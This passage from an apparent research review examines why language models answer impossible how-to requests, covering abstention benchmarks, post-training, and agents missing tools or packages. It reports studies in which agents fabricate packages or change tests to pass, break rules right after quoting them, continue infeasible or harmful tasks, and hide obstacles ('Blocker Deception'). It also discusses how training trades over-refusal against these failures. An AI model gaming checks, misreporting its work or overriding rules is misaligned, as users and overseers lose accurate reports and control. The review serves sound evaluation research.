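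Misleading text may matter as much as missing text. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these differed from a real package's name by one character, and four were parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework, that programmers can import in their code but can't install separately. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, which models then learn as the name to install. More text saying that these names can't be installed might correct some of the errors, but the models seem to have learned them from existing pages.

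None of these closed models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Running a version of Dasu and colleagues' test on the strongest models, with and without web search, would be cheap and would show how they perform.

### Sentences about impossible events

Research on simpler sentences seems to contradict the missing-text explanation. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that five base models gave to paired sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models gave a higher probability to the possible event in 93% to 98% of pairs. When the alternative was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they gave a higher probability to the more plausible sentence in only 74% to 84% of pairs.

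Kauf and colleagues suggested that reporting bias could explain the difference, because it makes unusual events look more common than they are. But people almost never write about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, and on this account their absence from text helps models correctly rate them as very unlikely.

The two positions are compatible, because a how-to answer depends on a different probability. The probability of a whole text is

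P(question and steps) = P(question) × P(steps given the question)

Suppose a question about importing tablature into Soundslice is one in a billion questions in a corpus, and steps follow 97% of such questions. The question and its steps together are extremely improbable, as Kauf and colleagues would predict. But once a user has typed the question, only the 97% matters. Missing text can therefore make an impossible request improbable without making steps an unlikely reply to it.

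Kauf and colleagues offered another explanation, that models learn which kinds of noun a verb accepts. "Bought" needs a buyer who is alive, and a model can learn this rule from ordinary sentences without ever seeing it broken. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found some support for the idea that models learn more than counts. They took phrases such as "baking a cake inside" and added endings that were probable (an oven), improbable (an airfryer), impossible (a freezer) or nonsensical (a sigh). All five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, gave each kind of ending a lower probability than the one before. A model that only counted word sequences in Dolma could not separate the first three kinds, or tell the impossible from the nonsensical.

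Hu and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, a neural model trained on the same corpus. It did learn the distinctions, and it learned the one between improbable and impossible events last. The text therefore contained enough information to tell them apart, even though the counts didn't show it.

However, this ability is fragile. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared an odd but possible sentence, "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with an impossible one that ends in "brake", a word related to cars. On pairs like this, every model they tested did no better than guessing, and on average the models gave a higher probability to the impossible sentence more than half of the time. Larger models were no better, and in the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance at any point in training.

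Both sentences must be almost entirely absent from any corpus, so their absence doesn't indicate which one is possible. The models seem to have relied on which word fit better with the rest of the sentence. The same tendency may favor names like dotenv-vault-lite, since "dotenv", "vault" and "lite" all fit a request about loading secret settings. The comparison is only suggestive, because Michaelov and colleagues used base models and all of their impossible sentences gave a human role to something that isn't alive.

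### Counting denials in an open corpus

A better test would hold the type of impossibility fixed and vary only how often a corpus states it. Missing features of programming languages would work well. Tutorials often warn that Python has no increment operator (the ++ that adds one to a variable in C and Java), because programmers coming from those languages expect it. Python's text strings also have no shuffle method, but few people have had reason to write that down. Both features are missing from the same language, and neither absence follows from a mathematical rule.

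A researcher could collect a few hundred such features and count the statements in Dolma that each one is missing. OLMo-7B would be the natural model to test, since it was trained on Dolma. A search for one exact phrase would miss statements worded differently, so the researcher would have to try several wordings for each feature and check a sample of the matches by hand. The researcher would then ask the model how to use each feature and mark as false any reply that treats the feature as real.

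The main difficulty is that people tend to deny the features that many others ask about, so a feature with many denials will also have more questions and workarounds in the corpus, and any of these could help a model. To limit this problem, the researcher could match features on how often the corpus mentions them and how plausible programmers find them. With 200 rarely denied features and 200 often denied ones, a drop in false answers from 80% to 60% would be easy to detect, since the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points. A drop among well-matched features would be good evidence for the missing-text explanation. If the rates were about the same, the large models' advantage on theorems would probably have more to do with reasoning than with what people have written down.

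There may also be an easier version of this test. Dasu and colleagues have published all of their requests, so the web now has text saying that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. Once developers have trained new models on that text, anyone could test those models on the published names and on newly invented names in the same style. If the models' answers questioned the published names but still gave install commands for the new ones, written denials would work only for the names they mention.

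## How post-training, reasoning and instructions change abstention

Post-training and new instructions don't change a model's pretraining corpus. If either makes the model abstain much more or less often, missing text in the corpus can't be the whole cause of its false how-to answers.

### Abstention before and after post-training

*AbstentionBench* allows a broad comparison because it includes several models that share a base model. Researchers at Meta built it from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Questions with false premises, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, are the closest to requests about nonexistent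 features.

A small Llama model classified whether each reply abstained, and it matched human labels on 88% of a test sample. The main score was recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions that called for it. The researchers paid less attention to over-refusal because models were usually right when they abstained.

The table gives average results for the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and for the Instruct and Tülu models built from them. Meta made the Instruct models. The Allen Institute for AI made the Tülu models and released a copy after each stage of post-training.

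| Version | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu, after example replies | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu, after pairs of better and worse replies | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu, after rewards for checkable answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's Instruct version | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

The two finished 8-billion-parameter versions have the same pretraining, but one abstained on 51% of these questions and the other on 66%, so the difference must come from post-training. Size mattered less, since Meta's Instruct version with 405 billion parameters abstained on 68%.

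These results don't fit the simplest version of the reward explanation either. If rewards for answering were the whole cause, abstention should fall during post-training, but both finished versions abstained more often than their base models. The size of the increase is uncertain because base models are poor at answering any kind of question and Tülu's training included examples from one of the test's datasets. The last Tülu stage, which rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and following checkable instructions, lowered abstention by only one or two points. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower abstention, since developers can reward it too, as in *Abstain-R1* (2026).

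Contrary to the trend, Tülu's post-training made abstention less common when the background to a question lacked a necessary detail. Most of the drop came from the example replies, and the researchers suspect that few of those examples involved missing details. This is a missing-text explanation, but the text is missing from post-training. The gap would work like the one in the how-to tasks that Chang and colleagues collected from web pages, which all have a procedure.

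### Training models to reason

The largest drops in abstention in *AbstentionBench* came from training models to reason. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions, but a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning abstained on 46%. Similar training turned Qwen2.5 32B into s1.1 and lowered its abstention from 71% to 43%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points, respectively. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science problems, the subjects that this training covers most.

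The researchers suggest that rewards for definite answers caused the drop. That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1 itself, but both of the models they tested learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the rewards affected them only indirectly. If nearly all of that reasoning ended in a solution, a lack of unsolvable examples could explain the drop equally well.

Extended reasoning may also do some harm by itself. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at different points, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, to vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model. With more tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no such pattern. On science questions with their background removed, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

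Part of the drop may come from the procedure. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer", which could encourage a definite answer, and scored only the text after those words. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final reply left out, much as in the earlier study, where reasoning models' output repeatedly mentioned missing information.

### What newer models have scored

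The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and their scores can't be compared directly with those from more recent tests, which use different questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares several generations of OpenAI's models as agents running in the same software. The average abstention score was 33.0 out of 100 for GPT-4o, 49.6 for GPT-5, 40.6 for GPT-5.1 and 52.5 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Google's software, had the highest average at 59.5.

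A model can abstain more often without being better at recognizing when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, which they could decline to answer. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

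Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions that had no right option, but also on 63% of those that did. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions were probably sensible, since a model may not know the answer even when it is listed. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how much a missing answer changed that rate. Ho and colleagues found something similar when a stricter instruction made models reject both weak and strong research proposals. If a change in training or wording doubles abstention, it may only have made the model more cautious about everything.

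### Agents that lack a necessary tool

An agent can sometimes check directly whether a task is feasible, because its prompt lists every tool it has. Cheng and colleagues relied on this in their method, FeasiGen. It makes tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. From 2,327 tasks in four public test sets, it produced 1,036 infeasible ones. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. When the method left a task feasible and the cause was clear, it was usually that another tool could do the same job.

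The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model continues instead of stopping. It ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. These averages weight the four test sets equally, although the smallest has only 107 tasks and was unusually hard. Pooling all 1,036 tasks gives a range of about 22% to 65%.

Some of these continuations may have done no harm. The instructions forbade models to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge, so a model that gave the right answer from memory still counted as wrongly continuing. It is hard to know how often this happened, because the published number of infeasible tasks that each model "correctly completed" is identical to the number on which it continued at all, such as 223 for GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues also report the average cost of continuing and then failing, so the two counts can't both be right.

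Dividing the work between two models greatly reduced how often they wrongly continued on infeasible tasks. A planner broke the task down and identified the capabilities it needed, and an executor carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but with the same model as planner the rate was 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the executor. Across all eight pairs of models, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 19.6%. The planner's training did not change, so it apparently could identify most of the missing tools if the procedure made it look for them. However, the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that stopped every time would have scored 0%, so these rates can't rule out a rise in over-refusal.

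### Why reasoning helped in one test and hurt in the other

Cheng and colleagues also compared three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning lowered the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for the 35-billion-parameter model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the 397-billion-parameter model. Almost all of that increase came from one test set, where the largest model tended to suggest alternatives, such as outside services the user could try, after reasoning. Without reasoning, it was more likely to say plainly that it lacked the tool.

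The instructions could explain why reasoning mostly helped here but hurt in *AbstentionBench*. Before every task, Cheng and colleagues told the models to assess whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply with "STOP" and a reason. A reasoning model given this instruction will probably spend some of its reasoning on whether the task is feasible. In the main comparison in *AbstentionBench*, the models received no instruction to consider whether a question had an answer, so they could spend all their reasoning on finding one.

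Some evidence supports this explanation. The Meta researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question incorrect assumptions. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, with no significant loss of precision. But in the earlier study of unanswerable mathematics problems, reasoning models given a similar instruction still abstained correctly only 17% to 54% of the time. The instruction also can't explain why reasoning made the largest Qwen model slightly worse, since that model received the same instruction as the others.

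The two tests also differ in how they vary reasoning. Cheng and colleagues switched a reasoning mode on and off in models that already had one, while most of the evidence in *AbstentionBench* compares models before and after additional training. That training could have weakened abstention even if reasoning itself did not. A complete list of tools also gives a reasoning model something definite to check, since a missing tool is easy to find.

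FeasiGen has no condition without the feasibility instruction, so the published results can't separate these possibilities. Researchers could separate them with a fairly small experiment that runs the Qwen3.5 models on the same tasks with and without reasoning, and with and without the instruction. It could also include the original feasible tasks to measure over-refusal. If the instruction is the explanation, reasoning should reduce false continuations when the instruction is present and increase them when it is absent. If reasoning helps in both cases, the tool list or the models' training is the more likely explanation.

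### Agents asked to install software they can't obtain

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested the effect of instructions more directly. The agents had to set up a software project so that its tests would run. Each project needed a package that the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. An agent could make the tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests, so a pass proved fabrication.

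Missing text about the package can't easily explain fabrication here. In the runs whose logs Matter describes, the agents tried to install the package, saw the attempt fail, and then wrote a replacement.

The first controlled experiments used SetupX, a published agent for setting up software, running on Qwen3.5 Plus. With no rule against replacing the package, all 16 runs fabricated the package. Matter then added a rule that forbade replacing it and told the agent to report that it couldn't complete the setup. Fabrication fell to 15 of 24 runs, a statistically significant drop, but only five of the other nine runs ended in a refusal. The other four ran out of steps. Putting the same rule in the project's documentation had little effect, with 21 of 24 runs still fabricating the package. Many agents never opened the file.

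Some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. One wrote that it should report failure, then reconsidered, writing "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires," and created the fake package. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect its real reason for acting, but in this case the rule was clearly available to it.

Matter then built a simpler agent and used it to test several remedies from earlier research. The agent could run commands and finish with an explanation, so it could always have reported failure. The table shows in how many of the 16 runs for each model and condition the agent fabricated a package.

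| Addition to the simple agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming the tests | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

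Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. The rule had to name the forbidden behavior, and even then Qwen often needed a clear way to stop. With the direct rule alone, Qwen fabricated in only 3 of its 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When the reporting tool and automatic stop were added, 15 runs ended in a report. The remedies didn't cause over-refusal on a similar project that could be set up, which the agent configured in all eight runs under every condition.

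With samples this small, a result of 0 of 16 doesn't show that the problem has gone. An agent that fabricated in 17% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing 16 clean runs. The drop from 16 to 0 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3 and 0 could be. All of these runs used just two impossible projects. Reporting a problem also ended the run, so the agent could not report one and then fabricate the package anyway. Matter added this automatic stop because some agents had reported a problem and then continued working.

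The same remedy worked less well in other agents. Repo2Run, an older setup agent, fabricated in all 16 runs when the remedy used the agent's normal text commands, and in 13 when reporting and every other action became separate tools. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which contained repeated instructions to pass the tests. In SetupX, separate tools were enough. The rule and the model were the same in each case, so whether the model obeyed the rule depended heavily on the surrounding software and prompt.

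### Carrying on after noticing the problem

Agents that operate a desktop computer show the same tendency. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 90 tasks, 30 of them contradictory or infeasible. On average, the models showed that they intended to pursue the goal anyway in 87.4% of those cases. One task was to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory) on a 54-gigabyte disk. Claude Sonnet 4 called this unrealistic, then continued because the user had asked for it.

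Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behavior, so the 87.4% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The 30 tasks also include some that an agent can carry out but shouldn't, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone access to them.

Instructions again made a large difference. Across all 90 tasks, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 84.4% to 44.4% when the prompt told it to pause before each step and consider matters such as safety and feasibility. Claude Opus 4's fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that control robots, a defensive prompt raised average abstention from about 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Such large increases are useful only if the robots still carry out ordinary requests.

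More recent models can fail in a less obvious way, by doing part of a task without mentioning what stopped them from doing the rest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

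The cause of the increase from one model to the next is unclear, since both the corpus and the post-training may have changed. The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret, because adding them to Codex doesn't change the model's training. An unreported obstacle could mislead a user more than a failed task would, because someone who receives an analysis that looks finished has little reason to check whether the model could open all of the files.

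### What a fixed corpus leaves undecided

These results rule out missing pretraining text as the whole cause of failures on infeasible tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus went from fabricating a package in every run to fabricating it in none, with no change to its pretraining corpus. The results are much weaker evidence about failures to recognize that something doesn't exist. The agents that Matter tested could see that an installation had failed, and those that Cheng and colleagues tested had a complete list of their tools. ChatGPT may have had no such evidence when it told people to import tablature into Soundslice. Without such evidence, an instruction to stop if something is impossible can't help much.

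A defender of the missing-text explanation could also argue that a good instruction supplies the missing text. People may seldom write about a programmer giving up on a package and telling a colleague, and an instruction to do so would put the missing example into the prompt. This would fit the finding that a general policy had no effect on Qwen but one that named the behavior did. The results therefore don't rule out the weaker claim that gaps in the corpus make models carry on by default and that instructions can override this default.

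There is less evidence that rewards reduce abstention than the drop in reasoning models suggests. Only the last stage of Tülu's post-training comes close to isolating a reward for correct answers, and it changed average abstention by a point or two. In tests that urge agents to pass, such as Repo2Run, the pressure comes from the prompt, not from training. Training with rewards may be why models respond so strongly to that pressure, but none of these studies varied the rewards to test this.

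The agent results best fit the explanation that models recognize a problem but don't act on it. Models quoted rules before breaking them, called goals unrealistic before pursuing them, and noticed that tools were missing when a planning step made them check. But an instruction could also reduce fabrication by making a model more suspicious in general, as the Arctic questions suggest. To test this, researchers could add a rule like Matter's to Dasu and colleagues' requests for invented packages and mix in requests for real packages that few people use. Suppose the rule cut false install commands for invented packages from 90% to 40%. If models wrongly rejected only 2% of the real packages, they must have had some way to tell the two apart that they weren't using before. If they rejected half of the real packages, the rule would mostly have changed their default answer.

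## What happens when examples of failure are added to training

If false how-to answers come from missing text, adding that text should make them rarer. Researchers have tried versions of this with negated sentences, failed chemical reactions and math problems with no answer. Theorists have also worked out what a learner can conclude from true statements alone, and what changes when it also sees false statements labeled as false.

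### What true statements alone can teach

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner who sees only valid sentences of an unknown language can work out which language it is. To see why this is hard, suppose there are infinitely many numbered music programs, and either all of them import tablature or all but one do. The learner reads an endless series of true pages such as "Program 12 imports tablature", and every program that imports tablature eventually gets a page. If program 7 still has none after a million pages, the learner can't tell whether it is the exception or its page is still to come.

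The learner could always guess that the lowest-numbered program without a page is the exception. That guess would eventually be right if there is an exception, but if there isn't, the learner would keep changing its guess forever. A learner that settles on "no exception" after some number of pages can be wrong, because the exception could be a program that those pages didn't mention. With a single page saying that program 7 can't import tablature, the learner would know that program 7 is the exception.

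Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, applied Gold's problem to models that produce text. In their framework, a "language" is the set of all true statements in one possible world. The model has a list of possible worlds, sees random true statements from the real one and must produce new true statements. They ask for consistency, meaning the model eventually stops producing falsehoods, and breadth, meaning it can produce every true statement it hasn't seen.

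Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is possible for any list of worlds that can be numbered. In the example, a model could write only about programs with higher numbers than any it has read about. It would eventually pass the exception and make no more errors, but it would never write about program 7. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a model that writes one token at a time can't have both consistency and breadth when true statements alone aren't enough to identify which world is real, as is the case for most interesting lists of worlds. Adding labeled false statements to the training makes both possible for every list that can be numbered.

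The framework assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the training text contains no errors, and that every true statement has some chance of appearing in it. There are no prompts, and the guarantees concern what happens eventually, with unlimited data. These assumptions mostly help the learner, which makes the negative result more convincing and the positive one less so. Giving up breadth doesn't always buy accuracy, either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections of languages for which a generator must keep making errors at some minimum rate, however narrow its output. (These collections are too large to number, so the earlier guarantee doesn't cover them.)

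Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern for a program that checks a model's output. Their detector reads true statements and can look up whether a statement holds in any world on the list and whether the model would produce it. It must eventually decide correctly whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They proved that this is exactly as hard as identifying the real world, so true statements alone are usually not enough. (Their own illustration, in which each world is the set of multiples of some number, is actually a case where identification works, because the smallest number to appear reveals the set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

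Labeled falsehoods make detection possible for every countable list, but the proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. The detector only has to wait until a statement that the model would produce appears labeled false. This is closer to looking up answers in a complete record than to learning from examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled falsehoods a detector needs and whether wrong labels would make it fail.

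In the music example, one denial is enough because the learner is given that there is at most one exception. If any number of programs might lack the import function, and nothing else distinguishes them, each one needs its own denial. The theory therefore supports adding denials but gives no reason to expect that a few will be enough. Both papers present their results as support for training on human feedback, which supplies labeled bad answers, but only for a tiny fraction of possible statements.

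### Whether models learn what a denial rules out

In this framework, "Program 7 cannot import tablature" is a true statement. If the text eventually included a true denial for everything that doesn't work, a learner wouldn't need labels, because each denial would rule out the matching claim. The negative results apply to text that lacks such denials, as training text does under the missing-text explanation. But a learner can use a denial only if it can detect that the denial and the claim can't both be true.

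García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, tested whether training could teach a model to handle negation. They used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to generate 381,300 true and false sentences, about two thirds of them with a negation. For example, "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of human bodies" are both true. At first, Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, tended to call any sentence with a negation false. It correctly judged 2.6% of negated sentences like the one about human bodies. After training on 268,505 of the generated sentences, it correctly judged 97.2% of negated sentences of that kind.

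Further tests suggested that the model had learned less than this score implies. When García-Ferrero and colleagues trained it only on affirmative sentences, it judged 95.7% of new affirmative sentences correctly but only 6% to 7% of negated ones. When they trained it only on negated sentences, the pattern reversed, and it judged only 4.5% of affirmative ones correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was evidently ignoring the negation and giving a sentence and its opposite the same answer. The sentences followed 11 patterns, such as synonyms or parts of a whole, and training on any one pattern did not carry over to all the others.

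Results were better for different ways of wording a negation, where the model could often apply what it learned from one wording to another. García-Ferrero and colleagues added one type of negation at a time to the affirmative sentences, and three of the six types were enough for the model to score about 95% or more on every type. These models are now very old, and they had to answer "True" or "False" without reasoning first.

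Newer work finds improvement but no complete fix. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gave small models extra pretraining on negation tasks, which is closer to changing a corpus. BERT models improved by 5.1% to 25.5% on negated examples from one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but by at most 1.6% on a second test, and the related RoBERTa models gained little. Both are older models that classify text instead of writing it. Seo, Moon and Lim report in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* that larger models still have trouble detecting hallucinations when the text contains negation.

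A developer who adds the sentence "This program has no MIDI importer" to the training data can't assume that the model will stop giving steps for importing MIDI files. Adding the question "How do I import a MIDI file?" with that sentence as its answer is probably safer, because it also teaches the model when to use the fact.

### Learning from failed reactions and wrong answers

Chemists run many experiments that fail and publish few of them, so chemistry is a natural place to test whether training on failures helps a model. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that predicts the product of a reaction. The model had been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, nearly all of them successful.

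Toniato and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish successful reactions from failed ones. During reinforcement learning, the chemistry model predicted products, the classifier classified each predicted reaction as a likely success or failure, and training made the predictions classified as successes more likely. The failed reactions therefore influenced the chemistry model through the reward. They did not train the model to write out failed reactions. The table shows how often the model then predicted the right product for new reactions of one well-understood type.

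| Training method | With 22 successes | With 220 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the successes | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with 748 failures as well | 58.6% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning on 22 successes did not help: the model scored 54.9% both before and after. Adding the 748 failures through the reward in reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.6 percentage points. The paper's summary describes as few as 20 successes and at least 40 times as many failures, but the published counts give a ratio of 34 to 1. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning with the failures. So 198 more successes helped far more than 748 failures, though a real laboratory may have only failures available.

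These failures were also unusually informative. Toniato and colleagues generated them by taking the correct product and moving one atom to a wrong position. A molecule has only a few plausible positions for that atom, so ruling out wrong ones leaves few candidates for the right one. Someone who looks for an import function in the wrong menu learns much less about where it is, and the function may not be in any menu.

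A second test used real laboratory results and counted a yield of 1% or less as a failure. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% when successes were scarce and from 87.7% to 89.1% when the model had all the successes. Both tests measured accuracy only on reactions that succeed. The results therefore show that failures can improve a model's answers about reactions that work, but they don't show that the model learned to recognize a reaction that won't.

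Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a much larger gain on multiple-choice science questions. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on right answers and another on wrong ones, then scored each option by the difference

score = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

where P₊ is the probability from the version trained on right answers and P₋ is the probability from the version trained on wrong ones. Training on 6,615 right answers raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%. Using an equal number of wrong answers as well raised it to 81.2%, and most of that gain came from the first few hundred.

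A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much of the science needed for other questions. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the wrong answers helped the model use knowledge it already had, which would fit the view that models recognize more than they act on. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even random text from an unrelated test brought accuracy to about 70%. This suggests that subtracting the second score also helps by penalizing answers to which a model gives high probability after any question. The wrong options in a test may also share a style that the second version learned to detect. Every question had a correct option, and the method can't easily generate text, so nobody has shown that it would stop a model from inventing steps.

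### Teaching a model to decline

Training a model to reply "I can't do that" teaches it a habit, whereas a statement such as "Python has no ++ operator" teaches it a fact about one language. The habit may carry over to impossible requests that nobody has written about, but also to requests the model could have fulfilled.

Zhang and colleagues tried to teach the habit to LLaMA2-7b using Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example replies. They found that about 7.5% of the instructions asked for things a text-only model can't do, and that the example replies attempted them anyway. They then compared three changes. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies to those of Meta's chat version on ordinary tasks.

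| Training examples | Declined infeasible tasks | Declined feasible tasks | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 13.0% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Refusals replace the replies to infeasible tasks | 73.5% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| Refusals replace the same share of replies at random | 14.0% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| New infeasible tasks added, with refusals | 17.5% | 6.5% | 43.2% |

Random refusals mostly taught the model to decline things it could do, so it matters which requests the refusals follow. In the last row, the training data included the missing examples but kept the original false replies, and the model declined only slightly more infeasible tasks than before. Missing text alone doesn't easily explain this result. A smaller model showed the same pattern, declining 66.0% when the examples replaced the false replies but 25.5% when they were added alongside them. Removing bad examples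 seems to have mattered more here than adding good ones. If the same is true of pretraining, developers who add impossibility statements to a corpus may also have to find and remove pages that give steps for impossible things.

The share of preferred replies fell from 55.1% to 44.3%. The rate of declining feasible tasks rose by 1.1 percentage points, which is too little to explain that fall. The replies must have become less helpful in some other way, which the published results don't identify.

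In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterward. Refusals also fell for the other three models. This is better evidence that rewards for answering suppress abstention than the comparisons between ordinary and reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*, because these models learned from the rewards directly.

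Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and gave a point for replying "I don't know" to these. The table compares each model after standard training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Declined unanswerable math | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school math | Accuracy on competition math |
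|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For the three larger models, adding a modest number of unanswerable problems to training more than restored the lost refusals. The smallest model needed a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. The drops of 3 to 10 points on the competition test are uncertain because it has only 40 questions, but all four models got worse.

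Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for "I don't know" replies that they had produced themselves, after a prompt told them to reply this way if they didn't know. It gave them no new sentences about impossibility to imitate, so the recovery supports the reward explanation more than the missing-text one. Still, training needed both the unanswerable problems and the new scoring. Offering a point for declining is useless if every training problem has an answer, and models can't learn from unanswerable problems if no reply to them can earn a point.

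The 99% result on factual questions is striking because all of the training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but a model that had begun to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have produced the same result. Their tests don't rule this out, because all five that had answerable questions were also mathematical.

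### When declining becomes the default

The scoring itself can push a model toward over-refusal. Suppose a share u of the training problems are unanswerable, and the model can't tell which ones. If it has a chance a of solving a problem that does have an answer, then declining earns u points on average and answering earns (1 − u)a. Declining pays whenever

a < u / (1 − u)

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, the model should decline any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. That threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable and to 100% when half are, so in the last case a model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would do best by declining everything.

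Real models can partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, which limits the damage. When Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems in training to 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. They don't report how much of the drop came from refusals and how much from mistakes. Errors in the training set may also have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems that an OpenAI model had made unanswerable and found that about 13% were faulty. If some of these still had answers, training rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

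Whether a given amount of over-refusal is worthwhile depends on how often users ask for impossible things. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced the false replies, if 50 of every 1,000 requests are infeasible, the new training produces about 30 more correct refusals and 10 more wrong ones. If only 10 are infeasible, it produces about 6 more correct refusals and 11 more wrong ones. The two increases are equal when about 1.8% of requests are infeasible. The share may be well above that for a customer-support chatbot for a single product, and below it for a general assistant that people mostly use for editing text.

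### Impossibility statements that are wrong or go out of date

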